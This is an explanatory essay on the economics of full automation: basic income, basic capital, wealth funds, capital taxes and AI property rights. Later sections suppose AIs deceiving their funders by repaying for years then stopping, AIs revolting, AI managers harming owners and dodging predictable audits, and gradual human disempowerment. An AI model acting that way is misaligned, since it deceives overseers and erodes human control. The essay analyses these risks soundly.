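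Older Americans are already pulling ahead in wealth, even while people still earn wages. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that families headed by someone aged 75 or over are now the wealthiest, while the youngest families' wealth fell between 2022 and 2025. CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S.* puts the rise in the oldest group's net worth at 37 percent. Stock market gains explain much of this, which shows how wealth diverges when one generation owns most of the shares and another depends on its pay.

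Charitable foundations could also take a growing share. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year. If capital earned 10 percent or more a year, a foundation could spend the minimum and still get richer every year.

### Why poor countries would stop catching up

Over the past 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. They have plenty of workers and too little equipment, so they can raise output quickly by importing existing machines and methods, while rich countries have to invent new ones.

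Full automation would take away that advantage. Suppose one country has ten times as much capital per person as another. In the AK model, a robot produces the same amount in both countries. If both earn 10 percent a year on their capital and reinvest four fifths of that income, both grow 8 percent a year. The rich country then stays ten times as rich forever. Trammell expects national incomes to remain roughly proportional to the capital each country's people owned at the start.

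Countries with useful natural resources might still catch up. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil, not its workers. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, and foreigners own much of the resources in poor countries.

Inequality between countries is a worse problem than inequality within a rich country, because nobody has the power to tax the world. The US government could redistribute wealth among Americans if voters wanted it to, but the government of a country with few companies has little to redistribute.

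### Paying people or making them owners

Suppose the government of the invented economy takes a fifth of all income and divides it equally. It collects 200 and gives each of the hundred people 2.

| Group | Income per person before | Income per person after |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 540 | 434 |
| Next 9% | 43 | 37 |
| Next 40% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Poorest 50% | 0.2 | 2.2 |

Someone in the poorest half now has almost eleven times as much as before, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.90 to 0.72. The richest person is still nearly 200 times as rich as someone in the poorest half.

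The government could get to the right-hand column in several ways. It could tax capital income and pay everyone a *universal basic income*, a regular cash payment without conditions. It could spend the 200 on free housing, food and medical care instead. It could own a fifth of all companies through a *sovereign wealth fund* and pay out the fund's earnings. Or it could divide that fifth among citizens as shares, which economists call *universal basic capital*. In the first year, each of these is worth 2 a head.

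Trammell and Ho (2026) argue in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that proposals to give people a share of the capital differ mainly in how much control people get over it.

| Proposal | What a person receives | What control citizens have |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Cash | They vote for a government that taxes and regulates companies |
| Public services | Housing, food or care | The same |
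| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or services | Their government also votes as a shareholder |
| Basic capital | Shares and dividends | They can vote as shareholders themselves |

Trammell and Ho also consider devices that would let citizens switch off the equipment they own. They point out that a fund that uses its votes aggressively might influence companies more than millions of small shareholders who never read the ballot.

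Shareholders receive dividends even if a company leaves the country, whereas a basic income depends on taxing businesses the government can reach. Shares also grow with the companies, so their owners benefit from economic growth. If the economy grew 8 percent a year, a fixed basic income that started at a fifth of average income would fall to about 3 percent of it in 25 years.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) conclude for similar reasons that the only policies that would permanently reduce inequality after full automation are spreading ownership of capital and taxing capital to fund a basic income that rises with capital income. They add that owners would have a reason to lobby for a basic income that rises more slowly. Their analysis assumes that AI does what humans want.

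The disadvantage of shares is that people can sell them. Someone who receives capital worth 20, which earns 2 a year, could sell it, spend the 20 on a holiday and have no income afterwards. Growiec and colleagues therefore think basic capital must not be transferable. But shares that nobody can sell are much more like a basic income, because the owner can't borrow against them in an emergency or use them to buy a plot of land.

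People who wanted more security could use their basic income to buy shares, so it isn't obvious that governments should make that choice for them. Trammell and Ho offer three reasons for giving people capital anyway. First, some people would save too little, perhaps because they grew up in a world where they could always work. Second, widespread ownership might protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, so each person's shares would also benefit other people. Third, a large fund can make investments that a small saver can't. This third reason favours a sovereign wealth fund over individual accounts, especially if private companies continue to earn the best returns.

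Wider ownership could also help before full automation. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models households that earn wages and may also own part of the gains from automation. In the model, automation lowers total household consumption when ownership is concentrated, unskilled workers have trouble retraining and old equipment quickly becomes obsolete, but raises it when ownership is broad, retraining is easier and equipment becomes obsolete more slowly. Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two cases. The scenarios don't show how much ownership matters by itself, because they change several conditions together and Bayraktar chose many of the numbers.

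### Two funds that already exist

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend every year since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2025 the fund held over $80 billion, more than $100,000 per resident, but the dividend was only $1,000. The state draws about 5 percent of the fund's value each year and now spends most of that money on public services. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to it. Alaskans own the fund only through their elected government, which gives them a much weaker claim than owning shares would.

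Norway's fund is much larger. At the end of 2024 it held 19.7 trillion kroner, about 3.5 million kroner or $310,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund's value a year, or roughly $9,300 a person, and puts the money into the national budget instead of paying it to individuals. The fund invests only abroad and owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. Norwegians therefore have a claim on foreign companies, including AI companies, that Norway could not tax.

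If automation raised returns to 10 percent and Norway's fund kept its value, the fund could pay out about $31,000 a person each year without shrinking. Norwegians would then have a reasonable income without working, though their share of a growing economy would fall if they spent the whole return.

Few other governments could quickly build a fund like Norway's or Alaska's. To match Norway's fund per person, the United States would need about $105 trillion, or 60 percent of all American household wealth. Norway and Alaska had oil under public control and spent decades saving the proceeds. A government that started now would have to tax people, borrow, or take shares from their current owners.

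### Proposals from 1964 to 2026

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade feared that automation would leave a few extremely rich owners and a large population working as their servants, which he called a "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise". The state could tax the owners and support everyone else. Meade worried that high income taxes would weaken the incentives to work and save, and he also wanted to spread property more widely. He proposed that the government tax gifts and inheritances, at higher rates for people who were already rich, and help people with little property to save. He also favoured some public ownership, with the profits paid to citizens as a social dividend.

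Under full automation, the welfare state would be easier to defend than it was in 1964, because it could no longer discourage people from working. But the worry that it discourages saving would become more serious, because growth would depend on saving.

Supporters of basic income include Elon Musk, the investor Vinod Khosla and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but proposals to spread ownership are getting more attention. Post Labor Investing, citing The New York Times, reports that in May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to examine universal basic capital, which could give every resident a stake in shares, bonds or a wealth fund. The order only requires studies, which will also cover subsidies for companies that keep their workers.

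Under a 2025 federal law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 10 percent a year, that would grow to about $5,600 by the child's eighteenth birthday, which would help the child but is far too little to live on.

Larger schemes have only been proposed. Growiec and colleagues describe one by Garman in which large companies would give part of their shares to a public fund, and every citizen would hold an equal stake in it. A company's contribution would depend on its sales in the country, so it couldn't avoid contributing by moving its headquarters. Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, in which governments would limit how many robots and chips can be built and auction permits to build them. The revenue would go to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would pay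 before they build, which would make the charge harder to evade, but governments would have to monitor closely where they do so.

Economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favour spreading shares in AI companies early, partly as insurance. If AI is modestly useful, the shares pay modestly and people still have their wages. If it replaces all workers, the shares should pay much more, just when people need the money. This argument is stronger for a fund of all companies than for shares in AI developers alone, because competition could keep the developers' profits small.

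### Basic income and the pace of automation

Some people would prefer to slow automation down rather than pay those who lose their jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models why companies might automate too fast. Suppose replacing a group of workers saves a company 30 a year, but those workers then spend 100 less. If ten similar companies share the lost sales equally, the one that automates saves 30 and loses only 10. Each company therefore automates, although together they lose more than they save.

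A basic income doesn't change this calculation in the model. It gives the same payment to people with and without jobs, so a layoff still reduces spending by 100. A basic income might even attract more companies by making business more profitable, and each company would then bear a smaller part of the damage it caused. But it does raise living standards, which gives governments time to do something else. Insurance that replaces part of a laid-off worker's wage would reduce the lost spending, and a tax on each task that companies automate would change their incentive directly.

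The argument depends on the money disappearing from the companies' sales, but the owners can spend or invest the 30 they save. The model may describe a sudden wave of layoffs quite well. It is less useful for understanding the economy after full automation, when no jobs remain to protect and people without property need an income however quickly automation happened.

### Which taxes could pay for it

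Taxes on wages would raise nothing after full automation. The alternatives differ in how much they could raise and how much they would slow growth.

Trammell recommends a high tax on capital, with higher rates for richer people. Its main drawback is slower growth. In the AK example, owners earn 10 percent, consume 2 and reinvest 8. If a tax takes 2, its recipients spend it all, and owners still consume 2, then owners have 6 left to reinvest. After 25 years the economy is 4.3 times its original size instead of 6.8 times.

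People with little property would still gain from the tax for a very long time. With it, someone in the poorest half starts with 2.2 a year instead of 0.2. If everyone's capital grew at the same rate as the economy, that person would be better off with the tax for about 127 years.

Trammell thinks taxing inheritances would do less harm to saving. About half of the money people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so they would have saved it even with the tax. A government could tax large inheritances and top up small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby.

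A flat tax on consumption wouldn't discourage saving if the rate never changed, since people would pay it whether they spent their money now or later. But it might raise little. Owners in the example consume only 200 of the economy's 1,000, so a 25 percent tax brings in 50, or 0.5 per person. Rich people could also put off spending until a government lowered the rate. And if AIs used much of the economy's output for their own purposes, human consumption would be a small part of what could be taxed.

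A land tax has the great advantage that nobody can move land or make less of it. But even a tax that took all of land's 50 would also pay only 0.5 per person.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing AI by the *token*, the small piece of text that a language model reads or writes. At a 10 percent rate, a customer would pay 10 cents of tax on a $1 bill. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens, and the money would go to the country where people use the AI, so countries that import AI would benefit too. The proposal would tax a household's chatbot but exempt AI that businesses use to make other things, such as the AI that runs a bakery's ovens. The exemption protects investment, but in a fully automated economy it would cover most of the work that AIs do. The proposal is meant for an earlier stage, when humans are still the main consumers.

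Economists disagree about whether such a tax would keep raising money. Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to become so abundant that it earns almost nothing, while chips and robots become scarce and earn nearly everything. In that case, a token tax would collect very little. A levy on AI did well in Wossnig's simulation because AI providers in it keep part of the value of cognitive work. The right tax therefore depends on how strongly AI providers compete, and a government could reasonably wait to see who makes the profits before choosing one.

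*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites Thümmel, who argues that governments should subsidise capital while automation is new, then tax robots once they are cheap and inequality has grown.

### Albrecht's objection to taxing capital

Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying a tax on capital through lower wages. Suppose savers will spend their money rather than invest it unless they earn 5 percent after tax. With a 20 percent tax, a machine has to earn 6.25 percent before tax to attract their money. Companies stop building machines that earn less, so workers have fewer machines to use and their wages fall, while savers still get 5 percent after tax in the long run.

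The effect is stronger when companies can easily replace people with machines, because a tax then makes them cut back much further on machines. Albrecht sees a contradiction here, because Trammell's forecast relies on capital that multiplies quickly and can go anywhere, and those qualities make capital hard to tax. An agreement between all countries would stop owners from moving their money, but they could still spend it instead of investing it.

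This objection is strong during the transition, when many people still live on wages, but much weaker after full automation. Owners then can't pass the tax on to anyone, because there are no wages left to cut and, in the AK model, a robot earns 10 percent however many there are, so building fewer doesn't raise the return. Owners can still stop saving, which limits how high the tax can go. If they require a return of at least 5 percent, a 20 percent tax on the return leaves them 8 percent and they keep investing, but a tax above 50 percent leaves them less than 5 percent and growth stops.

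A sensible government might therefore start with taxes on consumption or land and move towards taxing capital as wages disappeared. Korinek and Lockwood similarly favour relying mainly on consumption taxes during the transition, then on capital taxes if AIs come to use much of the economy's output.

### When capital moves abroad

A country that taxes capital on its own may soon lose that capital to other countries. Owners rarely move a factory overseas, but they can build the next one there. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and, after one raises its tax, puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country takes more than eight years to have twice as much as the other. At 10 percent it takes about four years, and at 100 percent about seven months. Trammell therefore expects full automation to make capital harder to tax, especially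 since robot factories wouldn't need to stay near skilled workers.

Tax havens would also become harder to pressure. Most are small today because an economy needs people, and larger countries can easily threaten them. In 2010 the United States made Swiss banks report their American customers by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments from the US. Under full automation, a country that attracted most of the world's new capital could outgrow any country that wanted to punish it. Trammell hopes AI might help governments monitor each other and keep their promises, but calls this hope tenuous.

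Public ownership is less exposed to this problem. If a government bought shares around the world while it could still tax wages, it would collect dividends no matter where the companies built their factories, as Norway does now.

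## What changes if AIs can own property

Basic capital and wealth funds divide up property that humans hold. If AIs earn wages and can own things, they can buy property too, and Assadi expects them to end up with most of it. He said on AXRP that AIs will be better workers than humans, earn more, and invest what they earn. He thinks this will happen almost regardless of what humans decide, unless nobody ever builds such AIs.

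AIs could come to own most property without taking any from humans. In the invented economy, humans receive 400 a year from property and AIs receive 600 in wages. If property returns 10 percent a year, the humans' property is worth 4,000. Suppose humans spend everything they receive, while the AIs put half their wages into new factories and reinvest whatever those factories earn. The AIs' property is worth 300 after one year, 630 after two and more than 4,000 after nine. Humans still have their original property and income, but now own less than half of the total.

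### How fast the human share could shrink

Beren argues that the human share would fall even if humans started out owning all the capital and AIs had to rent it. Owners couldn't judge how much rent each new AI business could afford, just as landlords couldn't judge what a factory would earn. The AIs would therefore keep some of the value, which they could invest and collect returns on.

If a fraction f of everything humans own passes to AIs in each round of investment, the human share after n rounds is (1 − f)^n. If output grows by a fraction g per round, human income is multiplied by (1 + g)(1 − f) each round. The table uses output growth of 10 percent a round.

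| Share of human-held value that leaks each round | Rounds until the human share halves | Rounds until it falls to 1% | Growth of human income per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 458 | 8.9% |
| 5% | 14 | 90 | 4.5% |
| 10% | 7 | 44 | −1% |

With a leak of 1 percent a round, humans own half the economy after 69 rounds. By then the economy is about 720 times as large, so human income has grown about 360-fold. Human income falls only if the leak is above about 9 percent. Humans' share of the economy can therefore shrink for a very long time without their income falling, although AIs whose incomes grow faster could still outbid them for land.

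These numbers depend on whether AIs get a share of everything humans hold or only of each round's gains. If AIs get 1 percent of the gains, human property grows 9.9 percent a round instead of 10, and the human share takes about 760 rounds to halve. Beren guesses that established owners get less than half of the value in today's economy. If AIs took half of the gains, the human share would halve in 15 rounds. But the newcomers who took value from established owners in the past were other people, so their success is weak evidence of how much AIs would take. A round has no fixed length, and Beren expects rounds to get shorter as growth speeds up.

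### What AIs would earn if copying were free

Assadi's forecast assumes that AIs will have money left over after paying their costs. That is doubtful if people can copy a good AI worker as easily as a file.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, works through this for *uploads*, computer models of particular human brains. An upload who works as a contract lawyer considers letting an investor pay for a copy of her. She agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, even after repaying a loan for its computer. If wages are still above that level, she agrees to another copy, and so on. Wages fall as copies are added, until they reach the lowest level that any capable upload will accept. This happens even if most uploads refuse to make copies on these terms, as long as the few who agree can't conspire to keep wages up. Many of the world's contract lawyers could be copies of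 one person.

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows until wages are near subsistence. An essay on Econlib accepts that this theory has failed for biological humans for centuries, but argues that it would apply to minds that people can copy like software.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, derives the wage that results:

w = (r + d) · P

Here w is a machine worker's yearly wage, P is the price of a computer that can run it, r is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. Suppose the computer costs 10,000, interest is 10 percent and prices fall 30 percent a year. The buyer needs 1,000 a year to match the interest and 3,000 to cover the computer's loss of value, so the wage is 4,000. If machine workers earned more, investors would buy more computers and run more machine workers. A year later the computer costs 7,000 and the wage is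 2,800.

With Hanson's illustrative numbers, computer prices and wages halve every two years. The number of machine workers more than doubles each year, and world output grows 45 percent a year. Humans can get rich if they keep a constant fraction of the capital, because the machines' wages go to whoever paid for the machines.

Hanson gave Gizmodo a fuller formula, in which the wage covers renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive workers to compete for the job. If hardware and power cost 4,000 a year, training costs 20 per copy and the extra is 80, the AI earns 4,100 and can save at most 80, or about 2 percent of its wage.

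At that rate, the AIs in the invented economy keep only 12 of their 600. If humans own the computers and paid for the training, they receive the other 588, for a total income of 988, almost as much as if they owned the AIs. Hanson likewise concludes in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that it makes little difference whether robots are slaves, free minds who must pay rent or be evicted, or free minds in debt. In every case, people who own land or machine businesses get much richer. The economist Bryan Caplan agrees in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* that machines would earn only their subsistence while humans lived well, because humans own much more than their labour.

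Low wages would make AIs accumulate property more slowly, but they might still come to own more than humans. The table shows how long this would take if all property returned 10 percent a year, wages stayed constant and AIs reinvested everything their property earned. It leaves out the computers that the AIs run on, so humans start with the same 4,000 as before.

| | AIs invest 300 of their wages each year | AIs invest 12 of their wages each year |
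|---|---|---|
| Humans spend everything their property earns | 9 years | 38 years |
| Humans reinvest four fifths of it | 23 years | about 190 years |

Hanson gives a reason to expect AIs to be this patient. New copies cost money, so the minds that earn the highest long-term return on their investments can afford the most copies. Over many generations, these minds would replace those that spend on luxuries. Hanson expected people who didn't join in to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage".

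AIs could earn much more if something limited copying. Hanson suggests that some families of copies would restrict their own numbers to recover the cost of their training. Governments could also ban or tax copies, though Hanson expects a ban to fail unless countries cooperate. An AI might also have a skill that no rival could reproduce for a while.

The extra income would then go to whoever controlled the copying. If the developer had the only copy of the software and decided how many AIs to run, it could keep most of the income. If a shortage of chips limited the number of copies, the income would go to the owners of chips. The AIs would keep it only if they could decide how many copies of them existed. Assadi doesn't list that right, but his forecast may depend on it more than on any of the rights he does list.

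### Who would pay to build them

Filan objected that nobody will pay to make AIs that keep their wages, so the proposal amounts to a pause on building AI. Assadi answered that AIs could voluntarily repay whoever funded them, or that funders could recover their money through a partial stake or tax.

A small stake or tax would still make some AIs unprofitable for their developers. Suppose an AI costs 100 to train. A developer who owns it outright profits if the AI earns more than 100 above its running costs over its lifetime, but a developer with a 10 percent stake profits only if the AI earns more than 1,000 above them. If free copying pushes wages down to running costs, the 10 percent stake is worth almost nothing.

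Assadi partly accepts the objection. He suggested on AXRP that AI property rights could be seen as a pause that takes effect only if alignment is hard. Developers who know how to make an AI repay them will build it, and those who don't know how won't, which he thinks is good. But developers pay for training before they find out whether the AI will repay them. An AI might hand over its wages for years and then stop. Assadi asked whether Filan had in mind an AI "playing the long game", and Filan said that was roughly it.

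Filan also wondered whether people might build AIs just to trade with them, for example to buy the cancer treatments they invent. Assadi compared this to a brilliant worker moving from India to the United States, which benefits Americans who receive none of the worker's wages. But Filan pointed out that he himself hadn't found it worth paying for anyone to move. Employers do pay, on condition that the person works for them. An AI could similarly owe its developer a period of work, with the cost of training as a sort of signing bonus. Assadi conceded that the bonus would be far too large, because he understands training to be about half of what a model costs over its lifetime.

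Loans are more promising. In Hanson's upload economy, a new copy borrows the price of its computer and repays it from its wages. If one copy deliberately defaults, lenders can refuse to deal with any copy of that mind. They can also lend to the whole family of copies at once. This works even when wages are low, as long as they cover the repayments. But a stolen copy that owes nothing can undercut one that has to repay its training, so developers would also need strong protection against piracy. Humans who wanted a lasting income would do better with stakes, which pay out for as long as the AI works, whereas a lender has no claim on an AI's wages once the loan is repaid.

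Assadi sees a safety benefit in making developers depend on repayment from their AIs. After Nat Turner's slave rebellion, a participant in Virginia's debate over abolition compared slavery to tiger farming, which might make the farmer rich but endangers the neighbours. Similarly, a company that owns AIs suffers only part of the harm if they revolt. If its income depended on its AIs' goodwill, it would lose money as soon as its training failed. This is a real incentive, but it rewards companies for making AIs generous to them, and those AIs could still be dangerous to everyone else.

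### The growth case for AI rights

In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Salib and Goldstein argue that AI rights would also make the economy grow faster. They would give AIs the right to own property and make binding contracts, and basic legal protection from threats and harm. They compare AIs that belong to companies with serfs and slaves, who had little reason to work hard or invent anything because someone else kept the proceeds. They cite Markevich and Zhuravskaya's finding that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by 39 to 86 percent and its GDP by nearly 18 percent.

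This history may not apply to AIs. Serfs had their own families and fields to save their strength for. Companies train AIs to do good work, and current models do it without pay. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI with human-level abilities will probably have some goals that its makers didn't intend, and will work harder if it can spend its wages on those goals. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much harder it would work.

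They also think owned AIs would end up in the wrong jobs. OpenAI might not let its best models do research for Anthropic, and an AI without wages can't see which work pays best. But a company that rents out its AIs can see what customers will pay, and it usually wants to serve the highest bidder. Markets already allocate other owned capital, such as trucks, fairly well. So the problem may be mostly limited to work for competitors.

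They also argue that AIs with rights could answer for their own actions in court. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank doubts that this would work well if AIs had limited liability, as companies do. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he argues that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, so their owners could divide a business among many of them and give each very little money. Someone with a claim for 10,000 might find that the entity responsible has only 50. Many entities would also run on the same model, so a single defect could make them all cause harm at once. Free copying makes this worse, because an AI that can save only 2 percent of its wages would have little money for damages.

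Even if AI rights sped up growth, humans would gain only if growth rose enough. Salib and Goldstein imagine that AIs with rights consume half of all resources. They argue that the economy would eventually be more than twice as large as it would have been without AI rights, and humans would then be better off with half of it. Reaching that point would take 38 years if rights raised annual growth from 8 to 10 percent, but 150 years if they raised it only to 8.5 percent.

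If the AIs' share kept rising, human income might never catch up with what it would have been had humans owned the AIs. Suppose the economy grows 10 percent a year with AI rights, but 2 percent of what humans hold passes to AIs each year. Human income then grows 7.8 percent a year, less than the 8 percent it would have grown if humans owned the AIs. The growth argument for AI rights therefore holds only if the extra growth more than offsets what humans lose to AIs. To address inequality, Salib and Goldstein propose taxing and redistributing large fortunes, including those of AIs, which would work if humans could still set and collect the taxes.

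### The law in 2026

AIs can't own property today. As Salib and Goldstein explain, the law treats an AI as the property of whoever created it, with no right to refuse work or keep what it earns. An AI can manage a company's money, as several did in Andon Labs' trials, but the company belongs to its shareholders.

Some American states have gone further and passed laws against AI *legal personhood*, the ability to hold legal rights and duties. Companies have legal personhood, as people do. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* adds Tennessee. Tennessee's bill passed the Senate by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2 in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

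Other states have considered similar bills. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. AI Frontiers reports that bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin specifically say that AIs can't own property, marry, hold corporate office or bear responsibility for harm. The summary of Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* rules out "any form of legal personhood", which seems to include the kind that companies have. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that AI isn't a person and can't shield anyone from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

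Some of these bills may fail. In *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, Trau (2026) reported in November that Ohio had no substantial AI regulations and was unlikely to pass any before its December deadline. States also face a conflict with the federal government, because President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that called, in part, for them to stop regulating AI on their own (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood*).

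Opponents of AI personhood think even company-like status would be dangerous. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that personhood for frontier AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous", and they want natural persons to stay in control. They base this partly on their view that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious. Consciousness matters less to the economic case, since companies own property without being conscious.

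The Regulatory Review essay objects that the state laws are premature and settle the question permanently. They may well be premature, but a later legislature can repeal them. Granting the rights by mistake would be harder to undo, because the government would have to take back property that AIs had already bought.

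## How far owners would depend on AIs

Laws against AI personhood prevent AIs from owning a farm or a factory, but not from running it. Under full automation, AIs would grow the food, repair the machines and keep the accounts. Owners would depend on them for goods, for skill, and for judgement about whether a business was serving its owners. People with property could insure themselves fairly cheaply against losing the goods, but would find it much harder to replace the judgement.

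### Food if the AIs stopped

If every AI in a fully automated economy stopped working one spring, harvesters, lorries and power stations would stop too. The world now usually holds grain stocks of about 30 percent of a year's use, or nearly four months' supply, and spring wheat takes about four months to ripen. People would therefore have just enough time to grow a new crop, provided they had seed, fuel, tractors they could drive and the knowledge to farm.

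Owners couldn't all go back to farming with hand tools. The world has about half an acre of cropland per person. Without fertiliser or machinery, that land might yield 200 kilograms of wheat a year, but a person living on bread alone needs about 260.

A city dweller today would also go hungry if farmers and lorry drivers stopped work. But those suppliers are millions of people who make their own decisions and need the money, and other people can learn to drive a lorry in a few weeks. Much of an AI workforce might run on copies of one model, so a single fault or decision could stop all those copies, and there would be no people who used to do the work to replace them.

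If basic food costs 0.1 per person per year in the invented economy, a year's supply for all hundred people costs 10. Humans in the paid-AI version receive 400 a year, so they could stockpile that much food for 2.5 percent of one year's income. For a little more, they could keep some simple tractors and pay a few people to stay in practice at farming. This would protect them from a breakdown, but not from AIs that wanted the food or the land for something else.

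### Machines that no human can repair

Owners don't need to understand what they own if they can hire people who do. A pensioner with shares in an oil company can't run a refinery, but if the refinery's manager resigns, the company can hire another one. After full automation, there might be no person qualified to take over from the AIs. If people stopped training as engineers in 2050 and careers lasted forty years, the last engineers would retire in about 2090, ten years before Filan's scenario takes place. AIs may also design machines that no human engineer has ever understood.

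An owner could still manage if AIs from several suppliers could do the work. The family with the automated bakery would then be no worse off than a baker today who can't mend an oven. But if only the oven maker's AI could mend it, the maker could take most of the family's 40,000 a year in repair charges, because a broken oven earns nothing. Buyers could guard against this by insisting on published designs and on machines that more than one AI can service.

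The switches that Trammell and Ho imagine would let owners direct their equipment, shut it down or destroy it. Owners would need skill to direct it well, but not to shut it down. If they shut down the only equipment that made something they needed, such as bread, they would also have to find another way to get it.

### Managers who know more than owners

Suppose a fund earns 10 percent a year when an honest and competent manager would have earned 12. After 25 years its owners have 36 percent less than they could have had, but their statements show only steady growth.

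Economists call this the *principal–agent problem*. A principal, such as a shareholder, relies on an agent, such as a manager, who knows more about the work and may want something different. The principal can pay the agent by results, inspect the work or hire someone else, but all of these require the principal to recognise good work.

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described a large-scale version, the *separation of ownership from control*, in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Many big American companies had so many small shareholders that none of them could control the management. Berle and Means classed 44 percent of the 200 largest non-financial companies, with 58 percent of the 200's combined wealth, as controlled by managers who owned little of the stock.

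American shareholders have nonetheless earned good returns over most of the century since. Many managers hold shares themselves, rivals buy up badly run companies, and auditors and courts catch some of the fraud. A pensioner who understands none of this still benefits from the work of people who do. Under full automation, AIs would do those people's jobs too, and if every fund used the same model, owners might learn nothing by comparing funds.

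The speed of AI managers matters as well. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a manager's decisions harms the owner, and the owner checks 100 decisions a day at random. The owner takes 100 days on average to find a harmful one, whether the manager makes 200 decisions a day or a million. But by then the slow manager has made 2 harmful decisions and the fast one has made 10,000. If the owner recognises only a tenth of the harmful decisions they check, the average wait rises to 1,000 days, and the fast manager makes 100,000 harmful decisions in that time.

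Random checks work even against a fast AI manager, as long as the owner can recognise harm and survive the delay. They are much less effective if the manager can predict which decisions the owner will check.

### What Anthropic's shareholders can decide

Investors in AI companies are already giving up control to other people. When Anthropic went public in November, it offered 980 million shares, all of one class. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

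| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
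| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

An investor who bought Anthropic's entire offering for $81 billion could still lose every vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports the company's warning that buyers of Class A shares will usually be unable to change the result of a vote. The co-founders could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep their say over the Class F vote. This is close to the reverse of the situation Berle and Means described, in which owners lacked control.

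If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. It lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to largely run the company until enough of them leave, and the trust to run it after that. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Anthropic says it chose this structure because of its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. Its directors have to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, and shareholders with more votes might push them towards profit. That is a reasonable argument for the structure, but it means small shareholders have to trust people they can't remove.

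Similar arrangements are becoming common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Investors haven't obviously suffered. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can insist on keeping voting control.

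A person who wants only an income doesn't need votes as long as the people in charge run the company well. But proposals for universal basic capital often promise citizens some control too. A government that gave everyone shares like Anthropic's Class A would give them an income but very little control.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry about control from single companies to the whole economy. In its scenario, people could lose control of the economy without any AI seizing power or making a sudden leap in ability.

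They start by observing that economies serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people choose what to buy, and partly because companies need people to do the work and make the decisions, so a company that planned something monstrous would have trouble finding staff.

AI then becomes cheaper and better than people at one task after another, including management. A company that waits for a human to approve each decision loses business to one that doesn't, so people hand over decisions as well as work. Wages fall, and ordinary people buy a smaller share of what companies sell. Young people and employers expect this and spend less on training, which makes people even less useful. Where markets already reward something harmful, AIs pursue it more effectively than people did.

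The decline could be relative or absolute. Even if humans grew richer, their share of the economy could become too small to influence its direction. If AIs outbid humans for land and energy, humans could no longer get what they need. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the loss of influence could become permanent, because people would be losing influence over the economy, culture and politics, and each of these affects the others.

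The weakest part of the case for human disempowerment is the step from losing wages to losing economic power. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that some humans will go on owning capital. If AIs earn no wages, those owners receive all income. If AIs do earn wages, those wages may stay low because AIs can be copied for free, and if they don't, governments could tax them at more than 50 percent. Competition doesn't force owners to give anything away either, since an owner can let an AI run a business without supervision and still collect the profits.

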